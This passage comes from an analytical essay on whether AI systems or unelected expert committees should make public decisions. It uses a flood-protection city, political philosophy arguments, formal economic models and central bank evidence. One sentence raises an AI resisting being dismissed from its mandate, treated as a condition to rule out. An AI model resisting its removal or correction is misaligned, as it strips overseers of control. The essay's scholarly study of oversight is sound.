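He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less stock and speeds up orders, but workers cannot find anything without the software. They know roughly why it stores goods this way, yet no one could follow all the steps. Danaher thinks that citizens need to know more than this when the state uses force against them. They must be able to scrutinise the factors that produce the result, though they don't need every detail. In the flood city, residents would need to know how much weight the AI gives to property and to people, not just that it balances the two.

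*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* responds that critics may overestimate the problem. Many systems use fairly simple models, such as decision trees, and there are promising methods for explaining individual results from complex ones. Danaher expects three obstacles to remain. Companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and systems interact with others written by different teams. A city could overcome the first by refusing to buy secret software. The other two are harder to overcome because a simpler model may be less accurate.

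Mikhail Volkov's reply to Danaher, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, bears on the first premise. If opacity is wrong only because it breaches a ruler's duties, an opaque algorithm that has no such duties does not necessarily commit the same wrong as an opaque minister. Volkov thinks that opponents of rule by algorithms need a different basis for their objection, but he does not conclude that such rule is legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) also argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on the subject.

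One answer to Volkov is that the council keeps its duties when it buys an algorithm. If it owes a family reasons for demolishing their house, it still owes those reasons after letting an AI choose the street, and it breaks that duty if the AI cannot supply them. This seems convincing as long as some public body is using the AI. If the AI had replaced every such body, it would be harder to say who was failing to explain the decision.

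Danaher's argument also covers experts, who may know more than they can put into words or explain to the public. It applies to heavy dependence on advice too, because councillors who vote for a plan they cannot understand have the authority to decide but little ability to assess the decision. A right to withdraw the AI's powers would not solve the problem, since its decisions would still be opaque while it held them. But Danaher wants people to weigh this loss of understanding against the benefits of algorithms, which may help an understaffed tax office to find tax evaders and might reduce officials' hidden biases.

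### Decisions that people can call their own

Landru's laws are, by assumption, both good and popular. Slater still thinks that a people governed by Landru would lack something, because it would no longer be the author of its common life:

1. A people governs itself only if it is responsible for the important decisions that shape its life.
2. It is responsible for a decision only if it authorised that decision and knew something about its content and the reasons for it.
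3. Under Landru, the people does not authorise the decisions.
4. Therefore it does not govern itself, even if Landru passes exactly the laws that it would have chosen.

Slater compares the people to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without permission. The assistant has wronged the employer even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture a week later. If the employer has told the assistant to make such decisions, the assistant wrongs nobody, though Slater thinks the employer may still feel that something is missing.

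Landru's supporters have their best reply to the second version. If a people can hand over its decisions without being wronged, better flood protection may outweigh the remaining loss. They can also ask how much voters must know, since most voters have never read most of the laws that bind them. Slater counts the election of representatives as authorisation. He adds that a general direction from the public may sometimes be enough, and that the few who understand an explanation can pass it on to others. These concessions keep his argument from ruling out representative democracy, but they also make it easier for an AI government to meet his requirements.

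Slater's argument applies to human deciders as well as machines. He directs it first at a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected legislatures with bodies of about 300 people, drawn by lot, that each deal with one area of policy. Even a perfectly representative sample is not the whole public, so the argument also rules out giving an expert committee the final say. Slater's remedy is a public vote, as in Ireland, where a citizens' assembly helped to set the question on abortion that voters then decided in a referendum. An AI could propose laws in the same way, but only if it could explain why it recommended them over the alternatives. A council that approves unexplained recommendations would not meet his standard, because it wouldn't know what it was authorising.

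### A record of moral achievement

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, thinks that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI. Objections to a ruling class of educated citizens, for instance, seem to lose much of their force if no citizen belongs to the ruling class. Donahue proposes an objection that he thinks applies to every form of epistocracy:

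1. It is valuable for a people, and not only for individuals, to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement.
2. A people can do this only if it has enough opportunity to make important decisions itself.
3. Epistocracy, whether people or an AI rule, does not provide enough opportunity.
4. Therefore epistocracy is flawed, however often its decisions are correct.

If the residents of the rich harbour district vote to protect the poorer district first and accept more flooding in their own streets, the city has done something admirable. An AI that imposed the same plan would keep the same houses dry, but the city would not deserve the same admiration, because the harbour residents would only have obeyed.

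But a people with the opportunity to act well can also act badly, and others may suffer for it. If the harbour residents vote for their own wall, families in the poorer district lose their homes for the sake of giving their neighbours a chance to be generous. Those families might reasonably prefer that the AI decide. Adelstein's point that past societies committed atrocities without recognising them reflects the same worry. Donahue's objection is therefore more convincing as a reason to value democracy than as a reason to accept it whatever the consequences. A people might also achieve something moral by giving up power that it knew it would abuse.

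The objection applies to general rule by experts as much as to general rule by AI. It hardly applies to a committee that sets interest rates, because a people that leaves those to experts still has plenty of important moral choices to make. Heavy reliance on advice would be a problem if the council took its moral judgements from the AI, because it would then be hard to regard them as the city's own. A people that delegated a power could later take it back, but in the meantime it would have no achievements of its own in that area.

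### Someone whom voters can remove

The case from accountability is the most familiar in everyday politics:

1. Whoever exercises public power should answer to the people who live under it, and they should be able to remove a bad ruler.
2. Voters cannot make an AI answer to them, and they often cannot tell which of the people behind it is responsible.
3. Therefore an AI should not exercise public power.

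The second half of premise two is an old complaint. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites four trends that Helen Nissenbaum described two decades earlier. Responsibility spreads among the many people who work on a computer system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer when something goes wrong, and software developers refuse to accept liability. Governments that buy AI from companies face a further difficulty. *The contractual vacuum* finds that the public authority remains formally responsible while much of the evidence behind its decisions lies outside it. A flood council could then be answerable for a forecast it cannot check.

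Defenders of AI rule can reply, as Sætra does, that the producers or a supervising council should be accountable for the system. Voters cannot remove the AI directly, but they can vote out the councillors who installed it and elect new ones who can replace it. However, removing a bad ruler also warns the next one to take care. Software cannot be deterred this way, so deterrence depends on the people who choose and supervise the software, and on voters knowing who those people are.

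If those conditions are met, accountability is compatible with an AI that has a limited mandate. It is hard to object to AI on grounds of accountability without also objecting to independent expert committees, because voters cannot remove their members either. If the AI only advises, the council is still formally accountable for whatever it adopts. But voters will find it harder to judge councillors who can always say that they followed the best advice available, especially if voters cannot check that advice.

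### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, objects to proposals that improve decisions by taking most citizens out of them. According to Slater, she finds in legislatures drawn by lot a "rule of the minority", even when the minority is a representative sample. Her broader objection is that such proposals require citizens to defer blindly:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can examine the decisions that bind them and try to change them.
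2. Citizens who have to accept whatever a better-informed body decides cannot do this.
3. Therefore a democracy may not require its citizens to defer blindly to anyone, whether the body consists of experts, randomly chosen citizens or an AI.

People do defer to surgeons and pilots, however, and would be foolish not to. They have good reason to trust a pilot who has a licence and a good record, and whose aircraft an inspector checks. A city with years of accurate forecasts from an AI, and independent engineers to test them, could rely on the next forecast for similar reasons. This argument works for flood levels but is much weaker for the weight that the AI gives to property, which is a question of value. Citizens who disagree with that weight need some way to argue about it and change it.

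Deference that starts with good reasons may also become blind. Drawing on Lafont and John Stuart Mill, Slater expects people with no direct role in decisions to lose the motivation to stay informed about politics. This prediction is untested, since no country has handed lawmaking to an AI or a lottery. If Slater is right, citizens would gradually become less able to notice when the AI no longer deserved their trust.

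Of the seven arguments, Lafont's applies most directly to dependence on advice. A council that follows the AI because it has no view of its own defers blindly, even though the law gives the council the final say. On this view, an expert committee is acceptable if the public can examine its reasons and get its decisions changed. So is an AI with a revocable mandate, as long as people are well enough informed to use the right to revoke it.

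### What language models can do for a democracy

Lazar and Manuali tested these concerns in mid-2024 by surveying attempts to use language models in democratic decisions and judging them by six values. Equality, authorisation and participation are valuable in themselves. The other three are valuable for their effects: conciliation between competing interests, the transformation of people's views through contact with opponents, and collective intelligence. The projects gave models four functions, and Lazar and Manuali suggested a fifth, informing the public.

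| Function | Example in the flood city | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Condense thousands of written comments on the five plans | Valuable if the summaries are accurate and neutral |
| Aggregating | Write a compromise that most residents should accept | Unsuitable for settling a dispute |
| Representing | Predict how each resident would vote, and vote for them | Worth an experiment, but a bad idea in principle |
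| Facilitating | Moderate an online discussion | Mostly harmless, with modest benefits |
| Informing | Translate the plans and help residents find advice | The most promising use, after suitable training and tests |

AI summaries could help more people take part, because officials cannot read every comment carefully. But researchers who used models to summarise public comments on AI policy for an American government agency found that the summaries changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models also tend to preserve common opinions and lose rare ones, so a summary might leave out a comment from the one resident who noticed that a planned wall would trap water behind a school. Human officials make mistakes too, but Lazar and Manuali want a higher standard for models because the same bias can affect far more cases and nobody can hold a model accountable. Some of their evidence about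 accuracy comes from older models, and newer ones may do better.

Their objection to aggregation depends less on the quality of the models. In the *Generative Social Choice* project, a model wrote new statements to represent participants' opinions, and 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali suspect that such statements may succeed by being vague, and that people would be less agreeable if they had more to lose. They also ask why the losing side should accept the result. After a majority vote, the losers can count the votes, but they cannot inspect or reliably repeat a model's process for reaching a compromise, and someone may have manipulated it. A procedure for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and Lazar and Manuali doubt that language models will ever meet these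 conditions.

Their further claim, that democracies hardly lack policy ideas, is less convincing for technical problems, because a council could easily overlook a good combination of pumps and marshes among 400 plans. The claim is more plausible for the dispute over which district comes first, where everyone already knows the options.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give another reason not to treat a model's synthesis as a decision. They argue that a people has no single will that exists before some procedure expresses it. Polls, elections and models all produce interpretations that vary with their design. They recommend using such syntheses to help people find common ground and reconsider their own opinions, but warn against relying on them so much that people mistake them for the public's judgement.

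A model that votes on a resident's behalf can miss changes in her views. If a harbour resident changes her mind after talking with a family from the poorer district, a prediction based on last year's survey won't reflect it. Such a model might still represent voters' preferences more faithfully than elected politicians, who often do so badly. But Lazar and Manuali value these changes of mind in themselves, and doubt that a population of similar models would have the variety of ideas that makes groups intelligent. They are also cautious about using models to moderate discussions, because the main shortage is of people willing to spend a weekend deliberating, and because people may compromise more readily when they meet in person.

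They therefore want language models to help citizens only outside formal decision-making, for example by translating official documents or reordering social media feeds to discourage extremism. This limit is stricter than most of the seven arguments require, since several would allow an AI to draft a law or decide minor matters under a mandate.

### Delegation that people can take back

Slater considers a country that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. A citizen who turned eighteen just after one vote would be nearly 68 before getting to vote on it. He argues that self-government is something a people has over a long period, so a single act of consent cannot secure it. In his view, the votes must recur regularly, though he doesn't say how often, and the voters must understand what they are approving.

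The city must also be able to run its pumps and choose its plans without the AI, or its legal right to end the arrangement is a formality. Independent engineers could know the system well enough to take over. The AI's mandate could lapse after two years unless the council renews it, with the AI's weights, forecasts and actual results published before each renewal.

Such a mandate would satisfy the arguments from equality, authorisation and accountability fairly well, and Sparrow's too if the AI could not resist being dismissed. Danaher and Lafont would also require that citizens can examine and contest decisions during the two years as well as at the end. Donahue's objection would limit the mandate, so that the city could let the AI run the pumps but would have to decide for itself which district deserves protection first.

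Revocation also works better for decisions that can be reversed. The council can change a poor pump schedule the following week, but if the AI has 200 houses demolished in the first month of its mandate, revoking the mandate won't restore them. The case for keeping the final say with people is therefore strongest for irreversible decisions, even when the AI has a good record on smaller ones.

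## When theory favours giving a decision to an expert committee

In many democracies, elected politicians have voted to let a committee of unelected economists set interest rates, partly because they doubted that they or their successors would do it well. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gives three reasons for doing this in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997). The first is that monetary policy is technical, although he considers this the least important reason. The second is that its effects take years to appear, and politicians rarely look beyond the next election. The third is that fighting inflation causes unemployment well before it brings any benefit, which tempts politicians to put it off.

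That temptation makes their promises hard to believe. If a government promises low inflation but workers expect it to give in before the election, they will demand higher wages now, and prices will rise anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A committee that never stands for election has less reason to break the promise, so people can plan on it with more confidence.

### Blinder's tax authority

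Blinder noticed that all three reasons also apply to taxes, and at first he could not explain why Congress kept tax policy for itself. He therefore sketched an independent tax authority, without quite endorsing it. Congress would decide what to tax, which activities to encourage and how to share the burden between rich and poor. Presidential appointees with fixed terms would work out the details. Congress could give the appointees limited powers to decide, or vote yes or no on their whole package, as it had done with a commission's list of military bases to close. It could also take back the authority's powers.

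Taxes differ from interest rates in that their details help or hurt particular groups. Blinder calls this a genuine dilemma. Lobbyists do the most damage where particular groups have much to gain, which is a reason to prefer experts. But choosing who gains is a value judgement, so there is also a case for leaving the decision to politicians. According to *Unheard Nerds*, a review of his later work, he still favoured a federal tax board but thought experts should not decide issues where value judgements are central. In *Worlds Apart*, Blinder (2026) still argues that the clash between economics and politics often blocks better policy.

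### Politicians who pander and judges who don't

Two formal models make the choice between politicians and experts more precise. The first is from *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), by the economists Maskin and Tirole. In each of two periods, someone chooses between two actions, one of which is better for the voters. The voters don't know which, but they believe that one action, the popular one, is better with probability *p*, which is at least one half.

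An official knows which action is better. With probability π, which is also at least one half, she wants what the voters would want if they knew as much as she does. Otherwise she wants the opposite, and the voters cannot tell which kind of official they have. She enjoys being in office and also wants to leave a legacy by choosing the action she prefers. The voters score one point for each correct decision, up to a maximum of two.

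In a referendum, voters pick the popular action both times and score 2*p* on average. Maskin and Tirole use the term "judge" for an official who keeps her post whatever she does. A judge follows her own preference, which gives voters an average score of 2π. Most of what Maskin and Tirole say about judges also applies to appointed officials with secure jobs, such as members of an independent expert committee.

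A politician faces an election between the two periods. If she values a second term more than her legacy, she panders by picking the popular action even when she knows it is wrong. The voters learn nothing about her from this choice, and their score is *p* + π, which is never better than both alternatives. If her legacy matters more to her, she follows her own preference, and the voters re-elect her only if she chose the popular action, because she is then more likely to share their interests. Their score is then π[1 + π + 2*p*(1 − π)].

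The table uses illustrative values, with a 70% chance that the official shares the voters' interests.

| Who decides | Score if the popular action is right 60% of the time | Score if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Judge | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Politician who panders | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Politician who follows her own preference | 1.44 | 1.53 |

Maskin and Tirole then suppose that the official has to study the question before she knows the answer. Let *G* be the satisfaction she gets from choosing her preferred action. A judge will study if the effort required is below (1 − *p*)*G*. For a politician who shares the voters' interests, the limit is lower because she could lose her job over an unpopular discovery. Her limit is (1 − *p*)*G*(1 − δ), where δ is the value of a second term relative to that of choosing her preferred action now. If *p* is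 60%, *G* is 10 and δ is 0.7, the judge will put in up to 4 units of effort and the politician only 1.2. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges or appointed officials may be the best people to make technical decisions.

They also conclude that elected politicians rather than judges should make the most important decisions, because a politician who faces a momentous choice cares more about her legacy and panders less. A flood plan is both technical and momentous, so the two conclusions conflict in that case. Their third conclusion is that if voters are likely enough to find out before the election whether a decision was right, even a politician who does not share the voters' interests has a reason to choose correctly. With a sea wall, voters may not find out in time, because it may stand for decades before a flood tests it.

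In the last version of the model, the action most people prefer may harm a minority. For example, a city might build a wall that protects most residents but pushes the water into one small neighbourhood. Judges do best when such harm is likely or severe, politicians when the danger is moderate, and a referendum when it is slight. This supports giving an independent body the power to stop a harmful plan, though that body need not also choose the plan.

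### Ambition in place of conviction

Maskin and Tirole's judge acts on her convictions, whereas the officials in the second model, from Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), act out of ambition. In this model, the result of a policy is the sum of the policymaker's ability, her effort and luck. She chooses how hard to work before she knows how able she is, and everyone else sees only the result.

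A bureaucrat wants her professional peers and future employers to think she is capable, so every improvement in the result helps her. A politician wants to be re-elected, so she has to do better than voters would expect from an average replacement, but she gains nothing by doing better than that.

Let *A* be the variance of ability across possible policymakers and *N* the variance of luck. If a good reputation and re-election are worth the same, the reward for a little extra effort is *A*/(*A* + *N*) for the bureaucrat and about 0.4/√(*A* + *N*) for the politician. For a simple task with *A* = 0.25 and *N* = 1, the bureaucrat's reward is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36, so the politician works harder. For a difficult task with *A* = 4 and the same *N*, the rewards are 0.80 and 0.18. The bureaucrat now works harder because the result reveals more about her ability. The politician works less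 hard than on the simple task because her ability, which she cannot change, will probably decide the election. The argument for bureaucrats therefore assumes only that they have more reason to appear talented, and doesn't require them to be more talented than politicians.

Alesina and Tabellini also consider a policy that divides a cake among three voters. A politician needs two votes, so she gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. She can also work less, because the two winners expect to keep their halves if she stays in office. Before they know who will be left out, the voters would prefer a bureaucrat told to divide the cake equally. If the bureaucrat may divide it arbitrarily, cautious voters may prefer the politician, who must at least give shares to a majority. The politician never wants to delegate the division to a bureaucrat.

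The second part of the work, by Alesina and Tabellini (2008), covers several tasks at once. Politicians are preferable if nobody is sure what society wants and flexibility is valuable, or if losers need compensation. Bureaucrats are preferable if politicians are short-sighted or if powerful interests have a lot at stake. In practice, politicians may delegate for other reasons. In a related paper, Alesina and Tabellini observe that politicians tend to delegate risky tasks, and that central banks are often scapegoats when things go wrong.

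### Tucker's tests

The former central banker Paul Tucker thinks that economists have made delegation look too easy. Expertise cannot justify it, he argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. The better justification is that insulated experts can keep a promise that politicians would break. But politicians struggle to keep promises in every part of government, so this reason alone would justify delegating almost everything, and Tucker names Blinder's essay as an example of where it leads. He therefore adds limits based on democratic values. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven criteria from the book *Unelected Power*. After a wide public debate, a legislature may give a task to an independent agency only if:

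1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. politicians would have difficulty committing themselves to the agreed policy;
4. people can be confident that the agency's tools will work, and experts outside the agency can assess them;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses or about society's values, or shift political power;
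6. the legislature can oversee the agency and judge whether the arrangement is working;
7. society can give the agency's members enough esteem that they will want to protect their reputations by pursuing the goal.

Further rules cover the design of the agency. Its goal must be one that outsiders can monitor, and if it has several goals, the legislature must rank them. Its members should have long, staggered terms and equal votes. In a lecture on his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker explains that voting disperses power and lets the public see disagreements. He lists tax and social security as tasks that fail the fifth test, and contrasts financial stability, which almost everyone wants, with environmental policy, on which the public is divided. He also thought that an existing agency, the American one for consumer finance, had vague goals and gave too much power to its single head.

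His fifth test conflicts with Alesina and Tabellini's result that voters wanted an official to divide the cake. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because their official follows an instruction to divide equally, so the voters have already made the value judgement. Equality is easier to define for shares of a cake than for flood protection, where it could mean the same spending per resident, the same risk for every house or the same loss as a share of income. Whoever chooses between these definitions decides who gets the wall.

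### Experts with different lives and incomplete knowledge

Both models treat experts as a random draw from some pool of candidates, but real committees come from a narrow part of society. Estlund's demographic objection, that educated voters may have hidden biases, therefore applies to these committees too. Seven engineers and economists may all own houses, live on high ground and have friends in the construction business. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, such a committee has a low π. Better training does not help, because the members already know which plan is best for the city but prefer another, perhaps without realising it. The city can widen the pool or require members to declare their interests.

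*On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons, 2022) reports and replies to an argument by the political philosopher María Pía Méndez that experts also lack knowledge that other people have. Méndez grants that a uniform group of well-informed citizens could choose suitable policies, but denies that they would know how less informed people want those policies carried out. She calls this the Information Gap Problem. For instance, flood engineers might correctly conclude that a street needs a barrier, but put it where it cuts off the elderly residents from the only shop.

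Gibbons gives three answers to the objection that experts may miss something. First, carrying out a policy well also requires political and technical knowledge, which poorly informed citizens lack. Second, the experts' better decisions elsewhere may outweigh the loss. Third, how much experts miss depends on the institution. A scheme that gives everyone a vote but gives some people extra votes keeps politicians partly responsive to everybody, and a lottery that trains a random sample of citizens before they vote would probably include few people with unusual preferences. He also doubts that a voter exam would empower a uniform elite, because many people would pass an easy one.

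The last two answers are of little use to a committee of seven, whose members have passed a very hard exam and whose decision leaves everyone else without a vote. His second answer is stronger, since a narrow technical task may need little local knowledge. Maskin and Tirole's model supports Méndez here, though they didn't intend it to. In the model, politicians pay for opinion polls and judges do not, which counts in the judges' favour because the polls are assumed to contain no information about which action is best. Maskin and Tirole admit that this assumption may exaggerate the case against elected officials. If residents know things that engineers don't, asking them helps to find the right answer.

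Gibbons worries more that people who stand to gain from an exam or an appointment will try to control it. He thinks the harm from this abuse could outweigh any benefit of expert rule.

A technical mandate can also hide a choice about who gains and who loses. Blinder points out that members of the Federal Reserve's committee can agree on every forecast and still disagree about interest rates, because they weigh unemployment and inflation differently. Ordering a flood committee to minimise damage in dollars favours protecting expensive houses, even though the mandate seems to pass Tucker's first test because anyone can monitor the goal. A council that gives this order without noticing its effect makes a large distributional choice by accident.

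### Which flood decisions pass

The city doesn't have to hand over flood protection as a whole. Some of its parts suit an independent committee much better than others.

| Task | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain walls and pumps to a standard set by the council | Passes | Inspectors can measure the result, and councils are tempted to postpone repairs |
| Enforce a ban on building in the flood zone | Passes in part | Developers will press for exceptions, but the boundary changes what people's land is worth |
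| Forecast floods and compare plans | Needs no delegation | Experts can publish their advice |
| Decide how much risk the city will accept | Fails | This is a question of values |
| Decide which district comes first or whose house to demolish | Fails | This is a big choice about who gains and loses |

Maintenance resembles monetary policy most closely. Families renovate their homes because the city has promised to look after the wall, but a council can skip a year of repairs and spend the money on something voters will notice before the election. A committee with its own budget could keep the promise, but if money ran short, it would have to choose which wall to repair first. The council could rank the goals in advance, for example by requiring the committee to bring every home below a certain risk of flooding before it tries to reduce the total damage.

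The choice among the five shortlisted plans fails Tucker's test for giving a decision to an expert committee, even though it is the most technical decision the council will make. It depends on whom to protect, and Tucker reserves that kind of choice for elected politicians.

### What AI changes

AI advice can weaken the case for experts by informing the voters. In the first table, a referendum is the worst arrangement when the popular action is right 60% of the time and the best when it is right 80% of the time. The judge's score stays the same because she already knew the answer, and her weakness was that she might not share the voters' interests. Real experts would also benefit from the advice, but it wouldn't change what they care about.

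Advice may also make politicians better informed. If studying a question takes 3 units of effort, the judge in the earlier example will do it and the politician won't. If an AI reduces the effort to 1, the politician will study it too. But advice that merely persuades voters brings none of these benefits.

AI advice does not stop a council from breaking its promises. Even with a perfect forecast of when the pumps will fail, a council can still spend the repair money on a festival. AI advice therefore weakens the argument from expertise, which Tucker already thought insufficient, but barely affects the argument from commitment.

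If the city has already decided to take a task away from the council, the choice is between the committee and an AI, and these arguments apply differently. Neither stands for election, so neither has the council's reason to postpone repairs. But an AI will follow a commitment only until someone changes its instructions. The council has not bound itself if it can adjust the weights a week before the election, though removing that power may leave it unable to correct a fault. Software also has no career, so the incentives in Alesina and Tabellini's model, like Tucker's seventh test, could apply only to the people who build and run it.

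Maskin and Tirole give a further reason for caution about relying on one AI for everything. If a single official with a 70% chance of sharing the voters' interests serves for two periods, voters have a 70% chance of two good decisions and a 30% chance of two bad ones. If a different official serves in each period, the average number of good decisions is the same, but the chance of two bad ones falls to 9%. Cautious voters should prefer to change officials, provided that the drawbacks of doing so are not too large. An AI that makes every decision in a city resembles the single official.

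Experts may be better than lay people at checking an AI's advice. Alesina and Tabellini argue that professional peers can judge technical work more accurately than voters can, and a drainage engineer is more likely than a shopkeeper to notice that a forecast assumes dry soil in November. That experts would check AI advice better is a plausible assumption, not an experimental result, and it applies only to questions of fact, not to the weight the AI gives to property. The committee members must also form their own opinions before they see the AI's. Otherwise their seven votes may repeat one judgement, in which case they are no more reliable than a single vote under the jury theorem, and the public won't see the disagreement that Tucker wants voting to reveal.

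An expert committee can check the AI without having the final say. Maskin and Tirole recommend independent evaluation boards that report on elected officials but share none of their power. They tentatively suggest that such boards should not answer to voters, since an elected monitor might pander too. A committee that tests the AI's forecasts and publishes the errors would fit this description.

### Who should choose an AI's values

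The choice between experts and the public also arises before an AI gives any advice, when someone decides which values it should follow. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares an epistocratic approach, in which developers rely on moral theories or experts in ethics, with a democratic one, in which the people whom the AI affects decide. Common training methods can be used with either approach, since experts or the public could rate the model's answers for training or write the list of principles that developers give it.

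Supporters of the democratic approach often argue that it works better because people know what is good for them and experts have biases. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and that if large groups judge well, a large group of experts might too. They find it more promising to argue that an AI with other people's values can coerce its users, for example by refusing to buy meat for them. Supporters would then have to show that an AI's values can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not prevent it in some other way.

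The first claim, about coercion, depends on whether people have alternatives. Someone whose assistant refuses to buy meat can use another assistant or walk to the shop, and is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. Experts could therefore avoid coercion by ensuring that people can choose between AIs with different values. They might also justify their own choice with a rule for moral uncertainty, which gives each moral theory a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted value. Democratic methods have difficulties too, because voting rules rest on values some people reject, and the values everyone accepts may be too few to guide an AI.

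Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining them. For example, the public could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add any the public missed. Steingrüber and Baum's point about alternatives gives the public a stronger claim in the flood city than in the case of a shopping assistant, because a resident who rejects the values behind the sea wall can't switch to a different wall. A choice between competing AIs would therefore not protect her from coercion. Experts could still tell the council how each set of weights would affect each street.

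## What the record of expert committees shows

If a committee can keep a promise that politicians would break, countries that leave interest rates to an independent central bank should have lower inflation. Economists have tested this for decades, because many countries have a central bank, politicians control some of these banks more than others, and inflation is easy to measure. Unlike most expert committees, central banks also make the final decision. Scientists advised governments on Covid-19 and vaccines, but others made the decisions, so the outcomes do not show how good the advice was.

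### Independent central banks and inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The inflation figures are averages for 1955 to 1988 (reproduced in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*). Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without raising unemployment.

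The result did not hold in a wider comparison. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, studied 62 countries from 1973 to 1994, using an index of each central bank's legal independence. In the 18 high-income countries, inflation was about 1.2 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in independence. Among the other 44, countries with more independent banks had higher inflation, though this could easily have been due to chance.

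Campillo and Miron then took account of eight other characteristics, including openness to trade, political instability, government debt and inflation between 1948 and 1972. The difference among the high-income countries shrank to about half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. Openness and debt were much better predictors. In the full sample, an import share one standard deviation lower was associated with inflation almost 8 points higher.

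With only eighteen countries and nine influences to separate, however, the analysis could have missed a real effect. Controlling for past inflation may also hide the effect of a bank that was already independent earlier. West Germany's central bank, for instance, could have kept inflation low both before and after 1973.

The economist Adam Posen raised a more basic objection, which Campillo and Miron describe. An independent central bank needs political support, and he thought much of it came from the financial sector, which dislikes inflation. If powerful groups already want stable prices, they may bring about both an independent bank and low inflation. Posen found that independence no longer predicted inflation once he controlled for the financial sector's opposition to it. Campillo and Miron found that this opposition did not explain much either, but his warning applies to anything else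 that makes a country both cautious about inflation and willing to make its central bank independent.

Suppose that central bank independence has no effect on inflation. Ten cautious countries have 4% inflation, and ten others have 10%. Eight of the cautious countries choose an independent bank, but only two of the others do.

| | Cautious countries | Other countries | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
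| Independent bank | 8 | 2 | 5.2% |
| Bank under political control | 2 | 8 | 8.8% |

A researcher who compared the two averages would find that independence "lowers" inflation by 3.6 points.

Newer studies try to avoid this mistake by following countries over time. Romelli (2025) and two co-authors examined legal reforms in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Reforms that strengthened independence made monetary policy more disciplined and credible, and larger reforms took ten years to reach their full effect on discipline. The effect was smaller in countries with weak democratic institutions. *Long Run Inflation* measures inflation itself and also finds much larger effects in the long run than in the short run. It finds larger effects in developing countries than elsewhere.

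The effect seems to depend on how constrained politicians already are. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that central bank reforms reduced inflation in countries with intermediate constraints on politicians. The reforms did little where constraints were weak, presumably because rulers could ignore the new law, or where constraints were strong and policy was probably reasonable already. This would help explain a result quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), that in 37 advanced economies the overall quality of institutions mattered for inflation and growth, while central bank independence made no significant difference. The 2008 paper also found that government spending tended to rise where the reforms reduced inflation, perhaps because politicians who could no longer please voters with low interest rates did so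 with public money instead.

A central bank can also lose its independence in practice while the law stays the same. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) therefore examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 and identified the politically motivated ones. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons, and people also expected it to be. This is the most direct recent evidence that political control matters, although a government that wants a compliant governor may have other policies that raise prices.

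Lawmakers have mostly continued to strengthen central bank independence. Reforms after 2016 increased it in 35 cases and reduced it in seven, according to a survey published by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. But SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* reports that when populism rises within a country, the legal independence of its central bank tends to fall. The commitment to independence that makes these committees useful depends on politicians choosing not to undo it.

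### Why groups of deciders do better

Central banks usually set interest rates by committee, and laboratory experiments suggest this is sensible. In Blinder and Morgan (2000), *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Princeton students played central bankers alone and in groups of five. They set the interest rate in a simulated economy that suffered a shock at an unknown moment. Random noise made the shock hard to spot, so the students had to judge when they had seen enough data to act. In a second task, they drew coloured balls from an urn and had to notice when the mix of colours had changed.

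Groups made better decisions than individuals in both tasks, and they were no slower, measured by how much data they needed before acting. It made no difference whether the groups decided by majority or unanimously. The published version, *Are two heads better than one?*, adds that a group did not just follow its average member or its best one, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

Blinder and Morgan repeated the experiment at Berkeley and got the same result. *Leadership in Groups* also found that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and that appointing a leader brought no benefit. The participants were 200 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in macroeconomics, according to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*. The finding about leaders gives some support to Tucker's preference for equal votes, though a student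 appointed to lead a group for an afternoon has little in common with the head of a central bank.

A separate experiment at the London School of Economics, *Committees versus individuals*, examined why groups do better. Committees of five again beat individuals. Majority voting accounted for part of the improvement, because it overrules the member who is furthest off. Sharing information and seeing how the others voted accounted for another part. Under Condorcet's theorem, any influence between voters is a danger, but these students benefited from it, probably because each could correct something that another had missed.

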